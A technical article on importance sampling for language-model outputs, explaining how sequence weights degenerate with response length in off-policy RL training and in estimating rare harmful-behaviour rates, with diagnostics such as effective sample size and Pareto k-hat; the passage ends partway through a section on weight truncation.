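# Importance sampling over long token sequences: how the weights degenerate and what that does to alignment estimates

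## Importance weights for generated text: the basic definitions

Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution using samples from another. It dates from the early 1950s, as Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) recount in *Importance Sampling*, and began as a way to make simulations more precise. People who work with language models face the same problem when they have responses from one model and want an estimate for another. The model that generated the responses is the sampler, also called the behaviour policy or rollout policy. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions. The model they want the estimate for is the target.

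This situation arises in at least three kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, developers update a model on responses that an older copy of it generated, because generating text is slow and expensive. Evaluators estimating how often a model does serious harm can collect more examples from a second model that does it more readily. A company may also use logs of an old agent to judge a new one before letting it act, which is called off-policy evaluation.

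Sampling directly from the target would avoid the problem, but it can require too many samples. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calculates that estimating a small probability ε to within about 10% takes roughly 100/ε direct samples. A behaviour that appears once in a million responses would therefore require roughly a hundred million samples.

### The identity and the weights

Write x for a prompt and y for a response. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the target gives y in reply to x, and q(y|x) the probability that the sampler does. Let f(x,y) be the quantity of interest, such as a reward, or 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The goal is the average of f over the target's responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by q turns it into an average over the sampler's responses:

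$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[f(x,y)] = \sum_y p(y|x)\,f(x,y) = \sum_y q(y|x)\,\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\,f(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[w(x,y)\,f(x,y)]$$

The weight of a response y to a prompt x is w(x,y) = p(y|x)/q(y|x), where p is the target distribution and q is the sampling distribution. The weight is above one if the response is more probable under p than under q, and below one if it is less probable.

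For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a refusal and a harmful answer. The sampler gives the harmful answer 10% of the time and the target gives it 40% of the time. The harmful answer then has weight 0.4/0.1 = 4, and the refusal has weight 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. In 100 responses from the sampler, we expect ten harmful answers. Their weights add up to 40, and dividing by 100 gives 40%, the target's true rate.

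Real responses are longer. A language model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of token probabilities, and so is the weight:

$$w(x,y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{p(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}$$

Here r_t is the token ratio at position t, y_{<t} denotes the tokens before that position, and T is the response length. The product of the token ratios is the sequence weight. For a three-token response, if the target gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the sampler gives them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1, the token ratios are 1.25, 1 and 2, and the sequence weight is 2.5. Because the ratios multiply, the weights tend to spread out as responses grow longer.

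The same formula covers an agent that alternates between generating text and receiving results from tools or websites. In *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of a widely used training library, Li writes out the probability of a whole run, including the environment's replies. If the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model took it, the probabilities of its replies appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The weight can therefore be computed without knowing, for example, how likely a website was to return a given page.

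The identity requires only that q(y|x) be above zero wherever p(y|x) is, which is called the support condition. A response that the sampler can never produce gets no weight, however common it is under the target. The condition can fail when software restricts which tokens can be sampled, even though a language model's raw output gives every token some probability. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of p, and top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that tokens outside the kept set then have a sampler probability of zero, while the target may still give them positive probability.

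In the two-response example, top-p sampling at 0.8 would discard the harmful answer, since the refusal alone has a probability of 0.9. The estimated rate of harm would be zero however many responses were sampled, although the true rate is 40%. Such settings occur in practice. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveys training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes, and cites one framework, ROLL, that samples with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training, seven had an uncorrected mismatch between the sampling distribution and the learner's.

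### Two estimators

Given N responses from the sampler, with weights w_i and values f_i, there are two standard ways to form the average:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i f_i, \qquad \hat\mu_{\text{self-norm}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The plain estimator divides the weighted sum by the number of responses, while the self-normalised estimator divides it by the sum of the weights, so that the normalised weights add up to one.

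An estimator's bias is the gap between its average result over many repetitions of the whole experiment and the true value. Its variance measures how widely the results scatter from one repetition to the next. The identity implies that the plain estimator has no bias as long as the support condition holds. Its variance is the variance of w·f under the sampler, divided by N. Owen warns that this variance can be infinite if the weights have no upper limit, even when direct sampling from the target would give a finite one.

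The difference shows up in small samples. If we draw only ten responses from the sampler in the example, we expect one harmful answer, but about 6% of the time we get exactly three. The plain estimate is then 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. The three harmful answers have a total weight of 12 and the seven refusals a total of about 4.7, so the self-normalised estimate is 12/16.7, or 0.72. That is still far too high, but self-normalisation always keeps the estimate between the smallest and largest observed values of f.

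The self-normalised estimate is biased. With a single response, the weight in the numerator cancels the one in the denominator, and the estimate is just f. Its average is then 10%, the sampler's rate, so nothing has been corrected. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the sample grows, so its square soon becomes small next to the variance, though the bias may be far from negligible with few samples. They also note that neither estimator always has the lower variance. If every response scores 1, the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1, while the plain estimate varies with the average weight. For other functions, the plain estimate can have the lower variance.

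Statisticians often self-normalise because they know their distributions only up to an unknown constant, which cancels in the division. Language models give normalised probabilities, so either estimator can be used for generated text. The self-normalised estimator has a slightly stricter support condition. It needs the sampler to cover every response the target can produce, because its denominator has to account for all of the target's probability. The plain estimator needs the sampler to cover only those where f is not zero.

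### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size (ESS) puts a number on the waste:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If ten responses have a weight of 1 each, the weights sum to 10 and the squared weights also sum to 10. The ESS is 10²/10 = 10, so every response counts in full. If one response instead has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the weights sum to 100 and the squared weights sum to 8,281 + 9 = 8,290. The ESS is then 100²/8,290, or about 1.2. The ten responses count for little more than one because a single response has 91% of the weight. This condition, in which a few samples carry nearly all the weight, is called weight degeneracy.

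The formula comes from treating the weights as fixed numbers and the values f_i as independent with a common variance σ². The weighted average then has variance σ²/ESS, the same as the average of ESS equally weighted samples. The formula is an approximation because the weights depend on the same responses as the values do. Elvira and colleagues trace it back to N times the variance of direct sampling from the target, divided by the variance of the self-normalised estimator. The usual formula loses that ratio's dependence on f, so a set of weighted responses with a given ESS may be good enough for estimating average reward but useless for estimating a rare harm.

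Weights can degenerate even when the product is short. Owen gives the example of estimating the chance that a software project with ten tasks of random duration takes more than 70 days. A first attempt sampled longer durations for every task, so each weight was a product of ten ratios. The ESS for 10,000 simulated projects was about 4.9, and one project had 43% of the weight.

### The policy gradient, and why training data are off-policy

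Importance weights enter training through the policy gradient. Let the target be a model p_θ with adjustable parameters θ, let R(x,y) be the reward for a response, and let J(θ) be the average reward. The direction in which to change the parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[w(x,y)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

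The term ∇_θ log p_θ(y|x) is the change in parameters that most increases the log-probability of response y. The formula adds up these changes in proportion to reward, so that responses with high reward become more likely. The first equality holds because the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The second is the importance sampling identity again, with the reward times the gradient in place of f. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient splits into one term per token, but the weight in front is still the full product. Many methods replace R with the advantage, which is often the reward minus the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt.

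Training is on-policy when the sampler and the target are the same model. Every weight is then 1, so the second form reduces to the first. Training is off-policy when the two models differ, which they nearly always do in practice, for two reasons.

One is staleness, the number of updates by which the sampler's parameters lag behind the learner's. Developers commonly generate a large batch of responses and split it into smaller ones, updating the model after each. By the last small batch, the model differs from the version that generated the responses, as *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains. Asynchronous systems run generation and training at the same time to use hardware more efficiently. Waiting for the few longest responses in a batch can leave hardware utilisation below 30%, according to *Importance Sampling Done Right with Off-Policy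 Data in Fully-Utilized LLM RL Systems* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026). Some systems therefore interrupt unfinished responses, update the model and continue with the new parameters. A single response may then contain tokens from several versions of the model, and the denominator of each token ratio has to come from the version that generated that token.

The other reason is engine mismatch. Most developers generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with different software, such as FSDP or Megatron. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the two can assign quite different probabilities to the same token even when the model's parameters are identical. For some tokens, one engine gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

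The cause is rounding in computer arithmetic, which makes the result of a long addition depend on the order of the terms. The two programs add in different orders and sometimes at different precision. The effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a tiny numerical difference can switch a token to another sub-network and then spread through all later layers.

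Most tokens are barely affected. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that training and inference software assign to the tokens of one sentence from the model Qwen3-8B, beginning "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The probabilities are almost equal at most positions, but at the word "that", the most probable continuation under the training software was a colon and a line break. In a training run with a smaller model, the average gap in log-probability was small, but the largest gaps were near 1.0, which corresponds to a token ratio of about 2.7 or its inverse.

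The two causes can be separated exactly. Let θ_old be the parameters that the sampler used, and write p for probabilities from the training software and q for those from the inference software. Then, as Zheng and colleagues show,

$$r_t = \frac{p_{\theta}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{q_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})} = \underbrace{\frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{q_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{engine mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{p_{\theta}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

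Suppose the inference software gives a token a probability of 0.50, and the training software gives it 0.48 with the same parameters and 0.60 after some updates. The engine factor is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, the staleness factor is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25, and the token ratio is their product, 0.60/0.50 = 1.2. Computing the 0.48 takes extra work because the training software has to evaluate the response with the sampler's old parameters. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) uses the same split in logarithms, where the two parts add instead of multiplying.

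### KL and chi-square divergence

How much trouble the weights cause depends on how far apart the two models are, and there are two common measures of that distance. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the sampler is the average logarithm of the weight over the target's responses:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the models are identical and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the models. In the example with the refusal and the harmful answer, KL(p‖q) is about 0.31 and KL(q‖p) is about 0.23. Training software often reports KL(q‖p), averaging log q − log p over the sampled tokens, because the available responses come from the sampler, q.

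The chi-square divergence is the average squared weight over the sampler's responses, minus one:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[w(x,y)^2\right] - 1$$

The average weight under the sampler is 1 whenever the support condition holds, so χ² is the variance of the weights. For large samples, the ESS is approximately N/(1 + χ²), as Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020) set out in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*. In the example, χ² is exactly 1, so a hundred responses have an ESS of about fifty. The paper also shows that, for any f between −1 and 1, neither the bias nor the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimator exceeds 4(1 + χ²)/N.

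The KL and chi-square divergences can disagree sharply, because KL depends on the logarithm of the weight and chi-square on its square. Suppose the target gives one response 1% of the time and the sampler gives it once in a million, while the two models agree on the relative frequency of all other responses. That response has a weight of 10,000. KL(p‖q) is only about 0.08 and KL(q‖p) about 0.01, which would look like close agreement. The chi-square divergence is about 100, so by the formula above, 10,000 responses from the sampler are worth about 99 from the target.

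## Why the weights collapse as sequences grow, and why the collapse can go unseen

The logarithm of a sequence weight is the sum of the logarithms of its token ratios:

$$\log w = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log r_t$$

Suppose the terms are independent and each has variance s². Their variances add, so the log-weight has variance v = Ts², which grows in proportion to the response length T. When T is large, the log-weight is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, so the weight is approximately log-normal.

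The mean of the log-weight follows from its variance. If log w is normal with mean m and variance v, the average of w is exp(m + v/2). The average weight under the sampler has to be 1, so m = −v/2. Applying the same formula to w² gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2] = e^{2m+2v} = e^{v}, \qquad \chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = e^{v}-1, \qquad \frac{\text{ESS}}{N} \approx e^{-v}$$

KL(p‖q) is the average of log w over the target's responses. When log w is normal, reweighting by w raises its mean by v and does not change its variance. The mean therefore rises from −v/2 under q to v/2 under the target p, so KL(p‖q) = v/2.

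If the log token ratios have a standard deviation of 0.02, about two thirds of the token ratios are within 2% of one, and most people would call the two models nearly identical.

| Response length (tokens) | Log-variance v | KL divergence | Median weight | ESS as a share of N | Share of responses carrying half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 67% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
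| 30,000 | 12 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0006% | 0.027% |

At 30,000 tokens, the ESS is about six millionths of the number of samples. A typical response has a weight of about 1/400, and on average one response in 3,800 holds half of the total weight. Keeping the ESS at half the number of samples at that length would require a standard deviation below 0.005. Doubling the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.04 would cause the same collapse at 7,500 tokens, because v depends on its square.

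Weather forecasting researchers ran into this problem long before language models existed. A particle filter tracks a changing system, such as the atmosphere, using many simulated copies of its state, and weights each copy by how well it matches new observations. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, showed that the log-weight of a copy is often close to normal, with a variance proportional to the number of dimensions d, which corresponds to the number of tokens here. In the Gaussian case, they found that the largest normalised weight tends to one whenever the logarithm of the number of copies grows more slowly than d. When they raised d from 10 to 100 in simulations and the number of copies from 316 to 100,000, the largest weight still moved towards one. Observation noise with much heavier tails did not prevent the collapse, although the collapse was slower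 with one version of it.

Length and staleness compound each other. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show without a normal approximation that the ESS is at most N·exp(−KL). In the log-normal case it is lower still, at N·exp(−2KL). They then assume that the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of updates since a response was generated, so a response's value falls exponentially with age. Their training method samples stored responses less often as they age. In their experiments it beat on-policy training, while replay without the age factor consistently made results worse. They acknowledge that proportional growth is a heuristic, and it may understate how fast the divergence grows. For small parameter changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so repeated updates in the same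 direction would make it grow faster than the number of updates.

### Few tokens carry most of the drift

Some of the argument holds even when tokens are not independent. The KL divergence between two models over a whole response is always the sum of the average divergences at each token, and the chi-square divergence never falls as a response gets longer. The normal approximation is less reliable, because it requires many small contributions and actual differences between models tend to be concentrated in a few tokens.

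*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the language model Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team measured how far the original and trained models' next-token distributions differed at every position in the trained models' responses to competition mathematics problems. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a training method called DAPO, and at more than 98% for a more conservative one called SimpleRL. On average, it was largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again near the end. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given text, spread its changes over many more tokens. These comparisons cover a whole training run. A sampler only a few updates behind the learner will differ from it by much less, but there is little reason to expect the smaller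 differences to be spread evenly.

The formula exp(−v) can be badly wrong when the differences between the models are concentrated in a few decisions. Suppose the sampler takes a certain line of reasoning 1% of the time at one point in a response, the target takes it 10% of the time, and the models otherwise agree. The weight is 10 for responses that take this line and 0.91 for the rest. The log-weight has a variance of only 0.057, as much as 142 ordinary tokens contribute in the earlier example, so exp(−v) gives an ESS of 94%, but the true ESS is 55%. With ten independent decisions of this kind, the formula gives 57% when the true ESS is 0.25%.

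The formula can also underestimate the ESS. If the sampler takes the line 10% of the time and the target 1%, the weights are 0.1 and 1.1. The log-variance is 0.52 and the formula gives 60%, but the true ESS is 92%. Very small weights raise the log-variance but do little damage, since they only mean that some responses count for little. The serious losses come from behavior that is common under the target and rare under the sampler. Reinforcement learning creates such differences when it reinforces a rare success. The most extreme cases may be rare, since *Sparse but Critical* found that training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already likely under the original model.

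Dependence between tokens can also make the tails heavier. If a few prompts or early choices lead into text where the two models disagree at every step, some responses will have a much larger log-variance than others. The average log-variance then understates how badly the weights degenerate, because most of the extreme weights come from the responses with the largest log-variance.

### How many samples are enough

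The ESS suggests that N has to be large compared with 1 + χ². But Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that a very different number of samples, roughly exp(KL), is necessary and sufficient when the log-weight stays close to its average under the target.

Write L for KL(p‖q), and let ‖f‖ be the root mean square of f under the target. If N = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, the plain estimator satisfies

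$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat\mu_{\text{plain}}-\mu| \;\le\; \|f\|\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{P_p\!\left(\log w > L + t/2\right)}\right)$$

where μ is the true average and P_p is probability under the target. The first term shrinks as the sample grows beyond exp(L). The second is small if few of the target's responses have log-weights far above L. In the other direction, if N = exp(L − t), then

$$P\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \ge 1-\delta\right) \;\le\; e^{-t/2} + \frac{P_p\!\left(\log w \le L - t/2\right)}{1-\delta}$$

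for any δ between 0 and 1. With too few samples, in other words, the average weight will probably fall short of 1, and the estimator fails even for a function that is equal to 1 everywhere. A companion theorem covers the self-normalised estimator.

In the example with 30,000 tokens, exp(KL) is exp(6), or about 400 samples, while the chi-square criterion gives exp(12), or about 160,000. Each further 10,000 tokens multiplies the first number by about 7 and the second by about 55.

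The figure of 400 is only a rough guide, because the theorem fixes the required number of samples to within a factor of about exp(s), where s is the typical spread of the log-weight under the target. Here s is about 3.5, so the factor is about 30 in either direction. A direct calculation shows that the estimator is only starting to work at 400 samples. Half of the target's probability lies in responses with weights above 403, which the sampler produces about once in 3,800 draws. Nine in ten batches of 400 will contain none of these responses, and the average weight in those batches will be about 0.5. Let f be 1 for responses with weights below 403 and 0 for the others. The true average of f is 0.5, but the self-normalised estimate in those batches is exactly 1.

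The two criteria differ because KL is the average of log w over the target's responses, while 1 + χ² is the average of w over the same responses. A few enormous weights can dominate the second average while barely affecting the first. In the example, half of the mean squared weight, and so about half of the variance, comes from responses with weights above exp(18), or about 66 million. The target produces such responses about once in 3,800 samples, so if f lies between 0 and 1, ignoring all of them changes its average by less than 0.03 percentage points.

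Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, relates this to what counts as a failure. The mean squared error can be infinite even when nearly every run gives an accurate answer, so a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but too strict as a requirement. He also shows that with fewer than about exp(KL) samples, the estimator fails at least half the time for at least one of two functions, the constant 1 or log w. With fewer than about χ² samples, the same is true of the constant 1 and w itself. The average of w under the target is rarely of interest, and rewards and indicators of harm are usually bounded, so the KL criterion is more relevant for a single estimate.

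Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove a lower bound in terms of chi-square for bounded functions. With ρ = 1 + χ², they show that as ρ grows without limit, a sample of size ρ^(1+δ) is enough for any δ > 0, while a sample of size ρ^(1−δ) leaves a substantial error with near certainty for some bounded f. The lower bound requires the variance of the weight under the target to stay below ρ², and they warn that this may fail in high dimensions. For log-normal weights, that variance is (exp(v) − 1)ρ², so the condition fails once v exceeds 0.69, at about 1,700 tokens in the running example. For long responses, the theorem therefore shows that N is large enough if it far exceeds the chi-square figure, but it does not show that so many samples are necessary.

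A training run computes thousands of weighted gradients, so an enormous weight that appears in one batch in a thousand will probably appear at some point, and it may do lasting damage. The mean squared error therefore deserves more attention in training than in making a single estimate.

### When long responses do not collapse

Length affects the weights only to the extent that differences between the models accumulate. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) likewise states the required sample size in terms of an "effective" dimension. For text, the equivalent would be the disagreement between the models, summed over the response.

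Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example of long sequences with harmless weights. The sequences are paths from one corner of an n-by-n grid to the opposite corner that move only up or right. The target makes every path equally likely. The sampler flips a coin at each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. A path has 2n steps, but its weight depends only on when it reaches that edge, and exp(KL) is about √(πn)/4. For n = 10,000, each path has 20,000 steps, and exp(KL) is only about 44.

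A response behaves in the same way if the two models differ at only one decision. In the earlier example with the refusal and the harmful answer, the ESS was half the sample, and it would stay at half for 30,000-token answers if the models agreed on every later token. But the agreement has to be very close, because a difference of 0.02 per token, which is nearly zero on most measures, is enough to ruin the weights at that length. Even for SimpleRL, the remaining 2% of positions would come to 600 tokens in a 30,000-token response.

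Short continuations also avoid the collapse. If both models continue the same 29,000-token transcript for another 1,000 tokens, the transcript is part of the prompt and adds nothing to the weight. The ESS in the running example is then 67%. The estimate covers what the target would do after that transcript, but not how often the target would produce such a transcript by itself.

A sampler can also be chosen to suit the quantity being estimated. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, for estimating the probability of a rare event A under the target, the number of samples needed depends on exp(KL(p_A‖q)), where p_A is the target distribution conditioned on A. The sampler q then only needs to resemble the target in cases where A happens. For a class of physical rare events, *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) constructs samplers that need only a bounded number of samples,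 however rare the event.

### What the ESS misses

In practice, developers judge a set of weights by the ESS computed from them. For 1,000 responses of 30,000 tokens in the running example, N·exp(−v) is 0.006, so the batch is worth less than a hundredth of one direct sample. The measured ESS can never be below 1, because the normalised weights sum to one, and a typical batch would show perhaps five or ten. This is far too high because the mean squared weight depends on responses with weights in the millions, and the batch contains none of them.

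An ESS of five in 1,000 is at least a clear warning, but the measured ESS can also be perfect when the estimate is worthless. In the earlier example, the target gives a certain response 1% of the time and the sampler gives it once in a million. A set of 10,000 responses from the sampler has a 99% chance of missing that response. If it does, every observed weight is 0.99 and the measured ESS is exactly 10,000, while the true figure is about 99. If the missing response is the harmful one, the estimated rate of harm is zero when the correct answer is 1%.

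The average weight is a partial check, because for generated text it should be 1. The weights are skewed, so most batches average less than 1 and an occasional batch averages far more. An average of 0.5 at 30,000 tokens is strong evidence that the sample has missed much of what the target does. In the example with the rare response, though, the average is 0.99, which few people would question. Self-normalisation removes this evidence, so it is worth recording the average before normalising.

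The ESS formula has a weaker basis than its popularity suggests. Kong proposed it in a 1992 technical report and applied it to missing data with Liu and Wong in 1994. Elvira and colleagues reconstruct the derivation and find that it ignores the bias of the self-normalised estimator, uses two successive approximations for the variance and drops a remainder term. Kong, Liu and Wong had acknowledged that this term was not guaranteed to be small. The derivation also assumes that all the samples come from one sampler, but batches in asynchronous training mix responses from several versions of the model.

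Elvira and colleagues compared the formula with the true ESS for normal distributions. When the sampler had the wrong mean, the formula always overstated the ESS, and by more as the mismatch grew. When the sampler had the right mean but was wider than the target, the true ESS for estimating the mean was sometimes greater than N, the formula's maximum, so a low measured ESS does not prove failure either.

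The formula also depends only on the weights, not on the responses themselves. Some algorithms resample the existing responses in proportion to their weights and then make all the weights equal. The measured ESS then returns to N, even if all N samples are copies of the same response.

One remedy that Elvira and colleagues suggest is to compute the ESS from |f|·w instead of w. If f is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest, this amounts to computing it over the harmful responses alone. A set of 10,000 responses with 12 harmful ones could then have an ESS of at most 12, which is a more honest description of what the data can say about harm. Sanz-Alonso proposes another version, based on the KL divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights:

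$$\text{ESS}_{\text{KL}} = N\exp\left(-\sum_i \bar w_i \log(N\bar w_i)\right)$$

Here w̄_i is the normalised weight. For the ten responses in the earlier example, one of which had 91% of the weight, this formula gives about 1.6 instead of 1.2. It is less sensitive to the largest weights, but it also has a minimum of 1 and uses only the weights of the responses that were drawn.

### Other tests for degenerate weights

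Chatterjee and Diaconis have a more basic objection to checking convergence by estimating the variance from the sample. The check passes once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance ε. They prove that for any ε there is a sample size, depending only on ε, at which the check passes with probability at least 1 − 4ε for every target, every sampler, and every f with a root mean square of at most 1. Since the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, the check will pass in cases where the estimate is wrong. Their upper bound on that sample size is about 2 × 10^303 for ε = 0.1, so the objection is theoretical.

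In Chatterjee and Diaconis's numerical example, the sampler flips 100 fair coins, and under the target each coin lands heads 70% of the time. They estimated the average weight, which is known to be 1, from up to a million samples. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and understated the actual error, because nearly all the sampled weights were close to zero and so had a small variance. Their theorem covers the plain variance estimate. They suspect that self-normalised versions have the same flaw but do not prove it, and they expect similar problems with estimates of the KL divergence.

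They propose averaging the largest weight's share of the total over many simulated batches of the same size, with a threshold of perhaps 0.01. In the coin example, this measure correctly showed that small samples had not converged. It takes a lot of computation for long text, since averaging over 500 batches, as they did, means generating 500 times as many responses. They also give a case where the measure wrongly indicates convergence. The sampler picks uniformly from a large number of items, and the target gives one of those items slightly more than half of its probability. Until the sampler picks that item, all the weights are equal and the largest share is tiny.

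In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights, about 95 out of 1,000. Its shape parameter k describes how heavy the upper tail is. The variance of the weights is finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean is finite if k is below 1. The diagnostic is the estimate of k from the sample, written k̂ ("k-hat"). When k̂ is below 0.5, the usual estimates work reasonably well. Between 0.5 and 0.7, they are still usable if the largest weights are replaced with smoothed values from the fitted distribution. Above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues recommend that software warn the user.

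The thresholds come from simulations in which errors shrank more slowly with added samples when k̂ was higher. With direct sampling, the variance of an estimate falls in proportion to 1/N, so making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many samples. At k̂ = 0.7 the variance fell roughly as 1/N^0.6, and the same improvement takes about 2,000 times as many. Vehtari and colleagues also found that the ESS of unmodified weights was highly unreliable when k was above 0.5, so it makes sense to check k̂ first. In tests with up to 64 dimensions, all of their methods eventually failed as the number of dimensions rose, even though the sampler differed only slightly from the target in each dimension.

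For text, the test for infinite variance would pick up the gradual kind of collapse, even though log-normal weights have a finite variance at any length and a theoretical k of zero. *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, a guide to the method, notes that weights with a finite variance can behave at realistic sample sizes as though it were infinite. By the log-normal approximation, 1,000 responses in the running example would have a k̂ well below 0.5 at 1,000 tokens, near 0.7 at 10,000 and above 1 at 30,000.

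The general k̂ cannot detect a response that is missing from the sample. Vehtari and colleagues recommend computing a second k̂ for the particular f of interest, using f·w, or √(1 + f²)·w if f can be zero. This helps when f can take very large values. If f is a harm indicator, the factor √(1 + f²) multiplies each weight by 1 or 1.41, which hardly changes the tail, so the second k̂ adds little information about harm beyond the general one.

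The log-weights are much easier to measure than the weights. At 30,000 tokens in the running example, they have a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so 100 responses are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.35. We can then predict the collapse from exp(−v), even though the sample is far too small to measure the ESS. If the log-weights are normal, their variance should be −2 times their mean, so a clear departure from this means that the normal approximation is unsafe. These calculations still extrapolate from the sampler's typical responses to ones it almost never gives.

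The most direct way to find such responses is to sample from the target, where that is possible and safe, and compute the weights of the samples. The average of log w over these samples estimates KL(p‖q). In the example where the target gives a response 1% of the time, 300 draws from the target would include that response with 95% probability, and its weight of 10,000 would be easy to notice.

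## The case for weighting whole sequences and bounding the weights

Most reinforcement learning for language models rewards the whole response rather than individual tokens. For example, a checker marks the final answer to a mathematics problem right or wrong. The off-policy gradient is therefore multiplied by the full sequence weight. Weighting each token only by its own ratio does not correct the distribution of the text before it, which still comes from the sampler, and this introduces a bias that grows with length. People who favour sequence weights accept their high variance because they think developers can limit it by allowing some bias.

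Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) came to this view at ByteDance after four training runs failed. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools, using 1,024 responses per step. The gradients suddenly exploded after a period of steady learning. Some of the failed runs were nominally on-policy, so they suspected that the gap between inference and training software was the cause and turned to sequence weights to correct it. They have since revised their post to correct several derivations and limit its claims to the runs that support them.

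### Bias, variance and the learning rate

Li and Liu (2025) judge an estimator by the progress it guarantees in a single update. Let g be the true gradient of the average reward J, ĝ the estimate and η the learning rate. If β limits how fast the gradient can change as the parameters move, a standard result gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\eta\hat g)]-J(\theta)\;\ge\;\eta\,g\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat g]\;-\;\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2$$

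Variance affects only the second term, which is proportional to η². With an unbiased estimator, the first term is η‖g‖², so a small enough learning rate always gives progress on average. Bias can make the first term negative, and then no learning rate guarantees progress. This is the main reason to prefer variance to bias.

The exact sequence weight has no bias, but Li and Liu's bound on its variance grows exponentially with length. The bound follows from looking at one token at a time. Given any preceding text, the average squared token ratio is one plus the chi-square divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. If that divergence never exceeds χ²_max, then multiplying over T tokens gives

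$$\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]\;\le\;(1+\chi^2_{\max})^T$$

In the running example, χ²_max is about 0.0004, and the bound at 30,000 tokens is about 160,000, the same as the earlier figure. With the best learning rate, the guaranteed progress is inversely proportional to the mean squared gradient estimate, so training would nearly stop.

The bound is a worst case because it assumes the largest divergence at every token. In the earlier example, where the sampler takes one line of reasoning 1% of the time and the target takes it 10% of the time, the mean squared weight is 1.82 at any length, while the bound exceeds 10²⁵ at 100 tokens.

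### What a cap removes

Truncation replaces the weight w with min(w, c), where c is the cap. The bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\min(w,c)\,f]-\mathbb{E}_p[f]\;=\;-\,\mathbb{E}_q[(w-c)_+\,f]$$

where (w − c)₊ is the part of the weight above the cap, or zero if the weight is below it. If f lies between −1 and 1, the bias is at most

$$m_c=\mathbb{E}_q[(w-c)_+]=P_p(w>c)-c\,P_q(w>c)$$

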